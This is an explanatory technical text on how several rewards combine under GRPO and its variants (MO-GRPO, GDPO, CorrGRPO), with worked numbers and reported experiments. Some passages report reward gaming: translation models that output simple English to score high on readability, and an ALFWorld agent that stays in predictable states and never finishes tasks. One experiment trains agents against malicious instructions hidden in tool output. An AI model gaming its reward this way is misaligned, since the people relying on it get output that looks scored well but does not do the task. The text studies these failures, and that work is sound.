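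Dividing by the mean also makes the advantages change when a constant is added to every reward, which doesn't happen in GRPO or Dr. GRPO. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant is still harmless. Suppose two answers out of eight are right. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the right answers get +3. With rewards of 1 and 2, the mean is 1.25 and they get only +0.6. With rewards of −1 and 1, the mean is −0.5, and dividing by it would give the right answers −3 and the wrong ones +1. The published algorithm would avoid this reversal because it skips any group whose mean isn't positive, but with rewards of −1 and 1 it would learn nothing from any prompt on which at most half the answers were right.

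## Adding several rewards together

Developers often train on the sum of several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Multiplying the whole sum by a positive constant keeps the answers in the same order, but multiplying only one of the rewards may not. Here are two answers to the same prompt:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | Total with harmlessness × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
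| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Answer B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Tripling the harmlessness scores gives B the higher total without changing the order on each property. On the original scores, A is 2 points ahead on helpfulness and B is 1 point ahead on harmlessness, so B has the higher total whenever a point of harmlessness counts for more than two points of helpfulness.

Adding a constant to one of the rewards doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher, because it raises both answers' totals equally. If one answer is better on both properties, it also stays ahead under any increasing functions of the two scores. The scales of the rewards matter only when there is a trade-off, where they determine how much of one property makes up for a loss in the other. This weighting can be accidental, because the gaps in a reward model's scores depend partly on how consistent the labellers were. A developer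 who adds the scores of two reward models may therefore give more weight to whichever property people judged more consistently.

### Rewarding answers that are good on every property

Wang and colleagues, whose log-sigmoid reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good, extended it to several properties. They wanted to reward answers that are good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum

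u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − r_ref,ᵢ),

where each property i has its own reward rᵢ and reference level r_ref,ᵢ.

Independence here means that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgement on one property doesn't affect the chance of a good judgement on another. Helpful answers can still be more harmful on average. Some such assumption is necessary because separate reward models contain no information about how the judgements are correlated. If an answer has a 60% chance of being good on each of two properties, its chance of being good on both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and is 36% under independence. The assumption could fail if, for example, lenient labellers tend to approve of an answer on both properties.

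In their example, one answer has a 0.9 probability of being good on each property, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw Bradley–Terry rewards have the same sum for both answers, because the odds multiply to 81 in each case. With β = 1, training on that sum favours neither answer, while training on the log-sigmoid sum favours the balanced answer by 0.81 to 0.45, or about 1.8 to 1. Each log-sigmoid term is at most zero, so an excellent score on one property can't make up for a very poor score on another.

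The sum has no explicit weights, but the reference levels have a similar effect. Lowering the reference level for the first property by 3 raises the balanced answer's probabilities to 0.99 and 0.9, and the other answer's to 0.94 and 0.99. The other answer then wins, by 0.93 to 0.90. If the raw rewards were added instead, a shift like this would not change which answer wins.

Wang and colleagues compared their log-sigmoid sum with weighted sums of the raw rewards, for which they tried nine weights and reported the best. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum won more often, both in training with PPO and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 answers, and its answers had two scores that were closer together. Wang and colleagues credit the gains in best-of-n sampling mainly to the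 way the rewards combine, because that method involves little reward hacking. Winning required doing well on both properties, which is what the log-sigmoid sum aims for, so a developer willing to trade one property for the other might judge the results differently.

### Normalising before or after the sum

GRPO normally adds the rewards first and then normalises the total within each group of answers. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total removes the overall scale but doesn't change how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. With the harmlessness scores tripled, B still gets a higher advantage than A.

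Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, normalise each reward first and then add the results:

A = Σ (rᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of reward i in the group. A positive affine transformation of any one reward leaves its term unchanged, as in GRPO with a single reward, so the sum doesn't change either. The constants can be different for each reward.

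Ichihara and colleagues also calculated how closely each reward correlates with the final advantage. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. In a large group, their correlations with GRPO's advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second reward. If each reward is normalised separately, both correlations are 0.71.

Separate normalisation still imposes weights. It multiplies each reward by 1/sᵢ, which depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose a third answer joins A and B:

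| Third answer's helpfulness and harmlessness | A's advantage minus B's |
|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | +1.53 |
| 9 and 1 | −1.53 |

In the first group the harmlessness scores are more spread out, so each point of harmlessness adds less to the total, and A gets the higher total. In the second group the helpfulness scores are more spread out, and B gets the higher total. In a group of only A and B, each answer gets +1 for one property and −1 for the other. Both totals are then zero, so the model learns nothing from the trade-off, however much A and B differ on either property.

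### Experiments with separate normalisation

Ichihara and colleagues first tested their method on a choice among 50 options with three rewards. Each reward reflected the option's underlying value plus noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. The second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. GRPO learned the less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while separate normalisation learned all three. This test suits the method, because the most variable reward was also the noisiest. But a reward can also vary a lot because the answers differ in an important way, and dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those differences too.

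They then trained language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' translations with the untrained model's. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
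| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO sometimes stopped translating and wrote simple English instead, because simple English got a high score for Japanese readability. The same thing happened with translation into Chinese, where the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

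Other remedies also worked. Ichihara and colleagues found that adding a large penalty for non-Chinese output cut its share to 1.2% with GRPO and raised GRPO's win rate to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. In the Japanese task, scaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated before training, prevented the problem and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. So most of the benefit seems to come from putting the rewards on reasonable scales, and little from normalising them separately in each group.

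In a third test, a reward for quality conflicted with one for keeping answers near a target length. GRPO raised the Llama model's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues count MO-GRPO's result as a success, but a user who cared mostly about quality might prefer the GRPO model.

### GDPO and the weight of rare results

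*GDPO* also normalises each reward within the group before adding them. It then normalises the sums across the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. This last step doesn't change the order of the answers, but it can change the size of the updates. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, with a single reward, this step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups and M is the number whose answers differ in reward. If three quarters of the groups have no differences in reward, the advantages in the remaining groups double.

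The argument for GDPO is that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two right-or-wrong checks. If one answer fails both checks, GRPO gives the other +1 whether it passes one or both. GDPO gives it +1 for passing one and +2 for passing both, before the batch step. Separate normalisation can also distinguish answers with equal totals, as *BalCapRL* (2026) points out, but it doesn't always. For example, if three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, their advantages are all zero with equal weights, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites. *GDPO* gives this example but says that the advantages are non-zero.

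When GDPO does separate answers with equal total rewards, it may rank them in an unwanted order. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and seven have the required format. A correct answer in the wrong format gets +1 for correctness and −2.65 for format, a total of −1.65. A wrong answer in the right format gets −1 and +0.38, a total of −0.62. Both answers pass one check, but training discourages the correct one more. In general, passing a check instead of failing it raises an answer's total by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that passes, so the checks that nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail have the most weight. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO's normalisation as an implicit form of reward weighting.

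In the tool-calling experiment described earlier, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.6 points on accuracy and 4.3 points on correct formatting. A second experiment rewarded mathematical answers for being correct and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 29.4% of the time after training with GDPO, compared with 23.1% after training with GRPO. With GDPO, 6.5% of its answers were too long, compared with 10.8% with GRPO. Before training, the model was right 29.8% of the time, but 91.5% of its answers were too long.

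Changing the explicit weights had little effect. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 points under either method. *GDPO* attributes this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had more effect. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

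The change works partly by removing a trade-off. Under the original rewards, whether a short wrong answer ranks above a long correct one depends on the weights. Under the new rewards, a wrong answer gets nothing, a long correct answer gets the correctness reward, and a short correct answer gets both rewards. This ranking is the same for all positive weights.

### Keeping the sum and changing the divisor

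Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the ordinary sum of the rewards and change only what GRPO divides it by. They replace the standard deviation of the total with

√(Σ ρᵢⱼ),

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between rewards i and j in the group and the sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. All answers in a group share this divisor, so their advantages keep the same signs, order and ratios as in GRPO. The developer's weights therefore survive, but so do any accidental differences in scale.

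Positive affine transformations of the separate rewards can change the advantages but not the divisor. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes every advantage ten times as large, which doesn't happen in GRPO. The divisor can also come close to zero. If two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated within a group, their correlations add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, which leaves only a small constant in the divisor. If the two rewards also have different scales, their totals still vary within the group, so the advantages can become very large.

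Hu and colleagues trained models to write code, using seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with their method solved 51.5% of problems, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. They also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the output of tools. On Agent Security Bench, their method raised a combined score for usefulness and security from GRPO's 31.4% to 47.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The new divisor leaves the ratios within each group unchanged, so it doesn't change the exchange rate between the rewards. The gains must therefore come from how much each group counts, the overall size of the updates or the balance with the KL penalty.

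### How normalisation enlarges a small bonus

A developer might expect a bonus with a tiny coefficient to matter only when the main reward is tied. With GRPO, the bonus can take over training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and received

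0.1 × (accuracy of this prediction − accuracy of the previous one).

Over an episode, all the accuracies except the first and last cancel, so the bonus adds at most 0.1 to the return, which is a hundredth of the reward for success.

When every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same main reward. If little else varies, the differences in total reward come almost entirely from the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's coefficient. In these experiments, GRPO normalised rewards across all the steps in a group, up to 200, so a single step could get a very large advantage. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in failed groups, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave advantages of similar size, and the agent's success rate ended at 0% or 1% with all three.

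The agent learned to stay in situations it could predict. This made success rarer, so more groups contained only failures and the bonus had even more influence. In the end the agent predicted every observation correctly and never completed a task. The table gives success rates late in training for a 4-billion-parameter model, mostly from single runs.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% |
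| Bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Bonus, leaving out groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus normalised separately, with limited influence | 31.2% |
| Random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the bonus still didn't help. Normalising the bonus separately, much as GDPO does, also prevented the collapse, but the agent did worse than with no bonus. The random bonus also seriously hurt the agent's performance, though the agent still completed some tasks, probably because it couldn't learn to control a random reward.

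The guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply to this bonus, although the bonus has a similar form. The guarantee requires a potential that depends only on the state, and here the potential is the accuracy of the agent's own predictions, which changes with the policy. The guarantee also concerns expected returns, where gains and losses at different steps cancel. This version of GRPO updated each step using that step's own normalised reward, so cancellation over the episode couldn't stop the bonus from affecting what the agent learned.

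### What one goal is worth in terms of another

Normalisation can remove the effect of arbitrary units, such as scoring harmlessness out of 10 or out of 100, but it can't determine how much extra helpfulness would make up for a given loss of harmlessness. Giving every normalised reward the same weight is also a choice, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that it may be a bad one when some goals matter more than others, as safety may matter more than style.

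A developer can give the normalised rewards other weights, but each weight sets how much one standard deviation of a reward counts, and the standard deviation changes during training. If the standard deviation of the helpfulness scores falls from 2 to 0.5, the same weight makes each point of helpfulness count four times as much. Fixing the scales before training avoids this drift, but someone still has to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. Answer A is better than answer B if that number is less than two, and whether it is cannot be determined from any statistic calculated from the scores.
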